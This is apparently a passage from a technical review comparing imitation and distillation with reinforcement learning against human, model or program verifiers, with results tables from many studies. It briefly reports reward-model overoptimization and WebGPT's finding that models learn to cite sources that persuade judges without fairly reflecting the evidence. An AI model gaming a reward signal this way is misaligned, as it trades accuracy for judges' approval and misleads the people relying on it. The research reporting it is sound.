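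Labelers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. For a 6.7-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model, the figure was about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT at that size.

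This gain is too large to have come only from imitating the posters more accurately. Labelers gave the top overall mark to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, 23% of those written by the posters and 45% of those from the reinforcement learning model. Perfect imitation of the posters would therefore have raised the SFT model's share by only about three percentage points.

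Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. A labeler who compares two summaries can penalize the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

The learned verifier had limits here too. Optimizing policies harder against an earlier reward model first raised labelers' ratings and then lowered them. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern with a synthetic judge, rather than people, providing the true scores.

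### Whether the references were the best people could write

The posters were writing for other Reddit users and had never seen the labelers' criteria, while the labelers had detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback from the researchers. The demonstrators and judges were therefore different people with different aims. The study shows that a policy can beat the demonstrations at hand, but these may not have been the best available.

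There is direct evidence that labelers could write better summaries than many of those in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, some by posters and some by SFT models, with small edits. Other labelers preferred the edited version about 85% of the time, without knowing which one had been edited. This figure isn't comparable with the 61% above, because the starting summaries were different and two versions of the same text are easier to compare.

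A fairer baseline would have had labelers spend as much time writing summaries as they spent comparing them. The researchers judged this prohibitively expensive. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

The references for news articles were even weaker. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave an average of 5.54 to the human-written references and 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article. The references came from the "highlights" on news websites, which are often written for readers who have already seen the headline. In 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 references omitted a key point and 10 added information not in the article. T5, a model trained on such references by supervised learning alone, scored 5.92. It therefore scored higher than its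 demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so exceeding weak references is not by itself evidence that training against a verifier helps.

### Demonstrators from the same pool as the judges

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came closer to using the same source for demonstrations and judgments. They trained GPT-3 models to answer open-ended questions using a text-based web browser and to cite the pages they used. A pool of 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. The instructions for the two tasks emphasized similar criteria, and the demonstrators knew that their answers should be relevant, coherent and well supported.

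The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, then applied it to a cloned 175-billion-parameter policy through reinforcement learning and through best-of-64 sampling.

| Comparison | Share of judgements favouring the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the clone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the clone | 58% |

The system that beat the demonstrators therefore combined imitation with a verifier at test time, without reinforcement learning. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how the clone and the reinforcement learning policy would have done against the demonstrators. The combined system's win rates of 56% against the demonstrators and 68% against the clone correspond to score differences of 0.24 and 0.75. That puts the clone 0.51 below the demonstrators, for an expected win rate of about 37% against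 them. The reinforcement learning policy's 58% win rate against the clone corresponds to a difference of 0.32, which puts it 0.19 below the demonstrators, for an expected win rate of about 45%. Human preferences may not follow the formula exactly, but reinforcement learning alone probably closed much of the clone's gap to the demonstrators without surpassing them.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model. It used more computation per question, and its 64 attempts let it visit many more websites and choose after seeing the results. The reward model was also trained mainly on data from clones and best-of-N policies, so it may have been less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone.

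A fair comparison also required tuning the clone carefully. Choosing the right number of training passes and the right sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between cloning and reinforcement learning.

### The same hours spent on demonstrations

Contractors took about 15 minutes per demonstration and about 10 per comparison. The final reward models were trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which took about as long as 10,700 more demonstrations would have taken. Those would have raised the number of demonstrations from 6,200 to almost 17,000, or about 1.4 doublings.

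Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the policy's reward-model score by about 0.13. If this trend had continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.19, enough for the policy to beat the original clone 55% of the time. That is close to the 58% for reinforcement learning, but well below the 68% for best-of-64.

This estimate extrapolates a trend beyond its data and uses a reward model's scores in place of human judgements. It also doesn't count computation, although reinforcement learning needs a lot of it for training and best-of-64 has to generate 64 answers to every question. Even so, the contractors' judgements seem to have helped more than the same hours of demonstrations mainly when the system could use them to select among many answers.

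### Why people may judge better than they write

Judging took contractors almost as long as writing in this task, because they had to check each claim against its source. Judging can still be more useful, because a judge can choose from many drafts while a demonstrator submits only one.

If the quality of a demonstrator's answers follows a normal distribution and a clone copies that distribution perfectly, the best of 64 answers from the clone will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the demonstrator's average. Judges can pick out that answer without knowing anything the demonstrator doesn't, as long as they can recognize a better answer. Real gains are smaller because clones are imperfect and judges disagree. In both studies of human feedback, two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A demonstrator who could write several drafts and have someone pick the best would also be harder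 to beat.

Effort may matter as well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who write demonstrations in bulk have little incentive to write detailed, insightful answers and may not know enough to do so. The same people may still prefer a detailed answer when they see one.

But Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages models to pick references that contractors will find convincing, even if these do not fairly reflect the evidence. A preference rate above 50% therefore shows that the answers appeal more to the judges, not necessarily that they are more accurate.

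### GPT-4 as teacher and critic

A language model does not get tired or need an incentive to write a full answer. If these are the main reasons why human judgements outperform human demonstrations, the advantage should shrink when a model supplies both. Sharma and colleagues tested this with about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The teachers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and the critics that judged answers were GPT-4 and Claude. The students came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The full recipe had three steps:

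1. The student learned by SFT from the teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions.
2. For each of the other 90%, the critic chose between an answer from the teacher and one from the student.
3. The student trained on these choices with DPO.

The researchers compared this recipe with SFT on the teacher's answers to all the instructions. Giving 90% of the instructions to the critic did little harm, because a Llama model trained on all the demonstrations was barely better than one trained on a tenth of them. They paired the student's answers with the teacher's because this produced better models than pairing two of the student's answers.

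The test was AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The result is a win rate. With GPT-4 as critic, the pattern was:

| Teacher | Critic | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4 | None | Equal to or higher than with GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic |
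| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers alone |

The last two rows are the closest to a same-source comparison. In one setup, GPT-4 answered all the instructions for SFT. In the other, it answered a tenth of them for SFT, and for the rest it supplied one answer in each pair and judged the pair. Its judgements added almost nothing to what the student could learn from its answers. The results with Claude were similar, and with a 7-billion-parameter Llama student, using Claude in both roles did worse than SFT on Claude's answers alone.

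The evaluation should have favoured the full recipe, because GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt, so the student trained on the preferences that the test would measure. But GPT-4 was also the teacher in the winning condition, and it may prefer answers that resemble its own. An independent evaluator would have removed both biases.

DPO may also have put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because the student's answers all came from its starting policy. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, an online version of DPO beat the offline version by about six points. The student's result is therefore stronger evidence against offline preference training than against reinforcement learning in general.

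### Why imitating GPT-4 worked so well

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem with 100 actions, in which the student almost never tries an action as good as the teacher's usual choices. They trained one policy with SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's actions and another with preference learning on 500,000 accurately labeled pairs of the student's actions. The SFT policy was more variable but earned more reward on average.

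This explanation fits the experiments with GPT-3.5 as teacher, where no answer in the training pairs came from GPT-4. It is less complete when GPT-4 was also the teacher, since every pair then included one of its answers. Another likely factor is that GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer to a much weaker student's. Training on such preferences mostly teaches the student to copy GPT-4, which SFT already does.

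The choice of student also had a large effect. Sharma and colleagues trained a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 7 billion parameters, on preferences between their own answers and then on each other's data. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed the results by less than 3 points, but the two students differed by more than 20. This suggests that better exploration by the student would not have been enough by itself. However, both students were much weaker than GPT-4, so the swap does not test what happens when some of the student's answers are better than the teacher's.

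They conclude that this kind of training clearly outperforms SFT only when the pretrained student is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher. The second condition cannot hold if the teacher is already the best model available. They still expect that feedback from models could work well if the student's attempts include good enough answers and the critic labels them accurately.

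They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, where earlier studies found clear gains over SFT. People often prefer answers that are better than the ones they write, and they usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them. For a language model, they argue, judging can take more compute than answering because the critic has to read the instruction and both answers.

### A win for reinforcement learning on instruction-following

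*Soft-SVeRL* reached the opposite result with a 7-billion-parameter student, Command R7B. The student trained with GRPO on about 56,000 prompts with explicit constraints, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier checked each of the student's responses against the list, and the reward was the share of items it satisfied.

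The final test, IFEval, checks similar constraints with ordinary programs, so neither the teacher nor the verifier judged the outcome.

| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89 |
| SFT on answers from GPT-OSS-120B | 81.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, checklists judged by GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, checklists judged by GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, one overall verdict from GPT-OSS-20B | 80.80 |
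| Reinforcement learning, one overall verdict from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact checks by a program | 88.92 |

Reinforcement learning with the 20-billion-parameter verifier beat an SFT run trained on answers from a model six times the verifier's size, but the verifier also had checklists from DeepSeek-R1, which the SFT run did not use. Without the checklists, reinforcement learning with this verifier scored 80.80, slightly below SFT.

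The run with one overall verdict from the 120-billion-parameter model is the best same-source comparison, because the same model either wrote answers or judged them, and no third model supplied a checklist. Training on its verdicts scored 3.65 points higher on IFEval than training on its answers. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so this lead is about 20 prompts, and the 2.27-point lead of the smaller verifier with checklists is about 12. Part of either difference could be chance.

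The larger verifier accepted only 55% of the starting model's answers that the programs passed, and rejected 71% of those that failed. It sometimes disagreed with the programs because it also judged content, such as whether a book counted as science fiction. When it judged single constraints, it accepted 86% of the satisfied ones. Reinforcement learning worked despite these errors, but it still needed a good enough verifier. In a shorter run with the starting model as its own verifier, the student scored 73.83, no better than before training.

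Checklist quality also affected the score. In similar 200-step runs with the smaller verifier, the score was 82.41 with checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and 75.07 with checklists from the starting model. Part of a judge's apparent value can therefore come from the source of its criteria.

SFT also harmed other skills more. It lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 87.60% to 83.60%, while reinforcement learning with the smaller verifier raised it to 89.60%. The researchers attribute this to SFT forcing the student to match the teacher's whole output, while reinforcement learning mainly changes what affects the reward. Filtering the teacher's answers with the same verifier might have narrowed the gap on IFEval, but would not necessarily have prevented the drop on MATH500.

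### Teachers with privileged information

A source can also become more useful if the developer gives it information that the student will not have. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) did this in *Better than Your Teacher* with language models that act in simulated environments, and they call the extra information privileged. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, it included the locations of objects and the best actions. In WebShop, a shopping task, it was a description of a suitable product, and in InterCode Bash, a command-line coding task, it was the correct command.

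LEAP is a version of DAgger in which the teacher, GPT-4o, uses privileged information to correct the student's reasoning and actions in failed attempts. The student trains on these corrections by SFT.

| Task and student | After cloning | After corrections | GPT-4o without the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 8 billion parameters | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop, 8 billion parameters | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
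| InterCode Bash, 70 billion parameters | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |
| InterCode Bash, 8 billion parameters | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |

On ALFWorld the student also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 76.1, the best result among the models tested by prompting alone. The lead on WebShop was only 3.4 points. In coding, the larger student only matched GPT-4o, and the smaller one stayed far behind.

These scores compare the student with GPT-4o acting without help. The teacher that wrote the corrections had much more information, including the best actions in ALFWorld. Choudhury and Sodhi's theorem only limits how far the student can fall short of this informed teacher. The student can therefore outperform unaided GPT-4o and still do worse than the demonstrator it learned from.

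The corrections also have to make sense to a student without the teacher's extra information. If the teacher names the drawer that contains a phone, the student learns to act on something it cannot know. A better correction explains that phones are often on desks, so the student should search there first. After one round of training, the success rate was 73.1% when the teacher used the least information, 91% when it used an intermediate amount, and 5.2% when its corrections openly revealed the answer.

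On ALFWorld, privileged information mattered more than the strength of the teacher. When the 8-billion-parameter student used this information to correct its own attempts, its score rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then 91.8%, the same final score as with GPT-4o as the teacher. Choudhury and Sodhi caution that other tasks may need a stronger teacher to use the information, and that a weak student may be unable to start improving.

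The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, which they considered impractical for such agents. They compared SFT with preference training on the same corrections, treating each correction as better than the student's own action. After one round, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld games was 91.0% with SFT and at most 71.6% with DPO. KTO, a related method, reached 88.1% when set to ignore the rejected actions, which made it behave much like SFT. As in the GPT-4 experiments, imitation worked better than offline preference training when the demonstrations were already good.

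### What differs between the studies

| Study | Demonstrations | What the judge or corrector had in addition | Use of the judgements or corrections | Final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Posters' own summaries | Training and explicit criteria | Reinforcement learning | Labelers |
| Nakano and colleagues | Contractors' answers | A choice between several answers | Reinforcement learning or best-of-64 | Contractors |
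| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4's answers | A choice between its own answer and the student's | Offline DPO | GPT-4 |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | GPT-OSS-120B's answers | Checklists in some runs | Reinforcement learning on new attempts | Programs |
| Choudhury and Sodhi | GPT-4o's actions | Privileged information | SFT on corrections | The simulated tasks |

The two studies of human feedback differ mainly in the quality of the demonstrations. In one, reinforcement learning clearly beat summaries that posters had written for another purpose. In the other, it probably did not beat answers that contractors had spent 15 minutes each writing to similar criteria, although best-of-64 did.

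It is harder to explain why judging helped with GPT-OSS-120B but not with GPT-4. One likely reason is the student's starting level. Command R7B already satisfied most of the constraints in IFEval, so many of its own attempts were good enough to reinforce, while the students in the GPT-4 experiments rarely wrote answers as good as the teacher's. The training methods also differed, since GRPO kept scoring new attempts while DPO used a fixed set. A constraint such as "three bullet points" is also easier to judge than the overall quality of an answer. No study here varied these factors one at a time with the same teacher and student, so it is uncertain how much each one mattered.

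The amount of help from the source differed too. In the GPT-4 experiments, each instruction required at most one answer and one judgement from GPT-4. The main reinforcement learning runs in *Soft-SVeRL* lasted 500 steps with a batch size of 256, so the verifier judged at least 128,000 attempts. Most checklists had between five and eight items, each needing a separate judgement, so the verifier made well over half a million judgements in total. One demonstration per prompt would have required about 56,000 answers. A judgement is much shorter than an answer, but the verifier could reason at length before giving it, so SFT might still be the better choice with equal compute.

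## Comparisons of distillation and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, so developers can train a model on them by reinforcement learning without needing a stronger model to judge its answers. Alternatively, they can distil a stronger model's worked solutions into the smaller one. Two companies tried both methods in 2025 and got different results.

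### DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1, and compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy of the smaller model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained another by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

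| Accuracy (%) | Direct reinforcement learning | SFT on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

AIME is a 30-problem mathematics competition for strong high-school students, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The distilled model scored higher in every comparison, with the smallest lead on MATH-500, where both models were close to the maximum score. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, more than the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

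The winning teacher, R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further SFT. Reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME accuracy of a related model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The table therefore compares reinforcement learning on a small model with imitation of a much larger model already trained that way. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve small models, but that improving the most capable models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

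*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports a much closer contest. The teacher, Magistral Medium, learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any teacher of its own, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter student in three ways:

| Accuracy (%), one attempt | Teacher | SFT on the teacher's solutions | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
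|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 70.8 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.4 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 50.3 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Distillation scored 13.1 points higher than reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison and about half a point lower in Mistral's, averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Using both methods beat distillation alone on all seven tests. But the resulting student beat its teacher only on MATH-500, so this is mainly evidence that reinforcement learning can improve on a distilled copy of the demonstrator.

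Several differences could explain why direct reinforcement learning did so much better at Mistral than at DeepSeek. Mistral's student had already learned to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started from a base model. Mistral's teacher was also somewhat weaker than R1. Finally, Mistral used a model already trained by reinforcement learning to judge the difficulty of 699,000 mathematics problems, and kept 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. The two reports do not separate these factors.

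Mistral's results also depend on the number of attempts. On AIME 2024, the SFT model scored lowest of the three students with a single attempt, but highest with a majority vote over 64 attempts (90.0%, against 86.7% for reinforcement learning alone and 83.3% for both methods). The test has 30 problems, so successive scores differ by only one problem, but larger studies have found a similar reversal.

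### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then over N problems:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k\;=\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Training can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%. But the trained model can never solve more than 60 problems, while the base model is expected to solve more than 60 with 18 attempts at each, and nearly all 100 with 256.

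Researchers sample n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

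They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, and lowered pass@256 on both.

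A high pass@256 can partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a grade-school test, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. The pattern was the same in coding, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

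"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Given many attempts at the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this was checked on only two problems.

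By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did clearly better than its base model at every k, which suggests that the teacher's solutions let it solve problems the base model could not.

These results matter less to a user who needs a single answer, since the trained models are much better at giving one. Pass@256 is the success rate a user would get from best-of-256 sampling with a perfect verifier, and it matters more for whether a student can beat a demonstrator. If a teacher solves problems that the student never solves in hundreds of attempts, the verifier has no successes to reward, as in the coverage theorems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training or better exploration would change the result. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook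 the trained one.

### What distillation adds

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and looked for its cause. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a typical GRPO group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Easier problems then determine how the model changes, which can make its rare successes on hard problems even rarer. After training, the smaller model had no successes on three of 18 test problems that it had previously solved only one to four times in 256 attempts.

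To find out what a teacher adds, Kim and colleagues compared two distilled models. One was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 samples from R1. The other was trained on a different teacher's solutions, only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that these solutions could teach better ways of reasoning but little new knowledge.

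DeepSeek's model had a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. The second model improved from 60% to 68% on single attempts at MATH-500, but its advantage disappeared as k grew, as it does after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of solvable problems only when it adds new knowledge. They call the usual comparison "apples-to-oranges" because reinforcement learning relies on what the model already has, while distillation can also draw on what the teacher has.

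The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of knowledge, because the second model learned from a different teacher and from at most 30,000 solutions, far fewer than DeepSeek's. More solutions to familiar problems might also have widened the range of problems it could solve.

Kim and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning does more than repeat a model's existing successes. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions, then on correct solutions from its reinforcement-learning-trained version:

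| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% |
| SFT on the base model's own correct solutions | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8% |
| SFT on the trained model's correct solutions | 74.2% |

A single round of filtering and imitation added less than a point, while reinforcement learning added twelve. But imitating the model trained with reinforcement learning recovered almost all of that gain, as in Wei and Kim's theorem on backtracking.

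### A few hundred demonstrations

Distillation from a strong teacher can work with surprisingly little data. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They kept all the answers, although only 85.4% were correct, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on them. They then compared the result with three public models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base model:

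| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 70.1 | 1,148 |
| SFT on R1's answers | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 13,975 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 68.0 | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 90.7 | 10,174 |
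| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 89.2 | 1,182 |

DAPO may have scored low on MATH-500 because its training accepted only whole-number answers. Hu and colleagues found that the distilled model changed its approach and re-examined its earlier steps far more often than DAPO-32B, whose style stayed close to the base model's. When they blocked the distilled model from using words such as "wait" and "alternatively", its performance fell but remained comparable, so it had learned more than R1's vocabulary.

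The opposite result is also possible on the same base model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning accuracy of base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters more than distillation did. Its largest comparison used DAPO-32B, which scored lower than Hu and colleagues' distilled model on all five of their tests. The outcome must therefore depend on the demonstrations, the tests, or both.

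The number of training problems is a poor measure of compute, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Each demonstration contains a long solution by a powerful teacher, while each problem in a reinforcement learning run often needs more than 16 attempts by the student. Training the student clearly takes less compute with distillation. But someone also had to train the teacher, and DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero alone generated about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each). Developers avoid that extra compute only if they can use an existing teacher.

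Long answers also take more compute each time the model is used. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 55.4%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. At equal training compute, however, a larger model trained on short answers was usually the better choice. They did not test reinforcement learning, but their results show that two models of the same size can use very different amounts of compute per answer. On AIME 2024, Hu and colleagues' distilled model generated nearly twice as many tokens as DAPO-32B.

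### Passing the base model's limit

More recent work combines the two methods to solve problems that the base model could not. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
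2. A teacher writes solutions to 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it does not solve within 256. The model learns from these by SFT.
3. The model then practises with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty, mixing some it can sometimes solve with some it cannot.

The new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these cases. They left 350 cases unsolved in total, so they also failed on about 38 that the base models had solved.

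Reinforcement learning did not achieve this alone, because each round included about 20 teacher solutions. That is far fewer than 800,000, but Hu and colleagues showed that 920 demonstrations can transform a model. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning. A run with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning would have helped separate the two effects. The benefit also varied, and with Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the full method on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, both with one attempt and with 256.

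Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One base model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% with one attempt. The test settings, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, probably lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit rather than to solve harder problems.

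### Reinforcement learning after good demonstrations

Developers often already have demonstrations and need to know what reinforcement learning would add. Sagtani and Garg measured this with a 3-billion-parameter model on their tasks about diagnosing failed training runs. In their pilot, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.785 and reinforcement learning from the base model scored 0.314. They then changed the research question, fixed the analysis in advance, and ran a longer, 60-step study.

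| Average score | Hard tasks | Less familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

In the planned analysis, which covered only the most relevant types of task, reinforcement learning after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks and 0.33 on the less familiar ones. Only the gain on the less familiar tasks was distinguishable from zero.

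The SFT model was still 17.2 points short of a perfect score on the hard tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve. But on 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it was not perfect, its three test answers all received the same score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Sagtani and Garg predict that reinforcement learning would help more where a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

The program that generated the tasks also supplied the correct answers as demonstrations, so no policy could beat the demonstrator. The study therefore measures only how much reinforcement learning can improve a model that has imitated the demonstrator imperfectly. Results could differ with weaker demonstrations. The study also used only one small model and one training run per method.

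Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a much larger advantage for reinforcement learning when they changed the rules of a task after training. In their card game, a model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the rules each time. They gave an 11-billion-parameter model an initial round of SFT, then continued with one method or the other:

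| Success under the new rules (%) | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation figures are for individual steps, not whole routes. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt said. Chu and colleagues tracked both methods against training compute, and SFT lowered performance under the new rules in every task, so more SFT compute would be unlikely to close the gap. They still needed SFT before RL because it taught the model a stable output format that the verifier could score.

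SFT does not always generalize this badly. In Sagtani and Garg's study, it raised the score on less familiar tasks by more than 50 points. Those tasks had new wording and new variants of the same faults, whereas Chu and colleagues changed what the correct answer was. When all the demonstrations follow one rule, a model can fit them without using the rule in the prompt, so a mixture of rules might have helped. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes changing the data, by filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL in models that process images and text.

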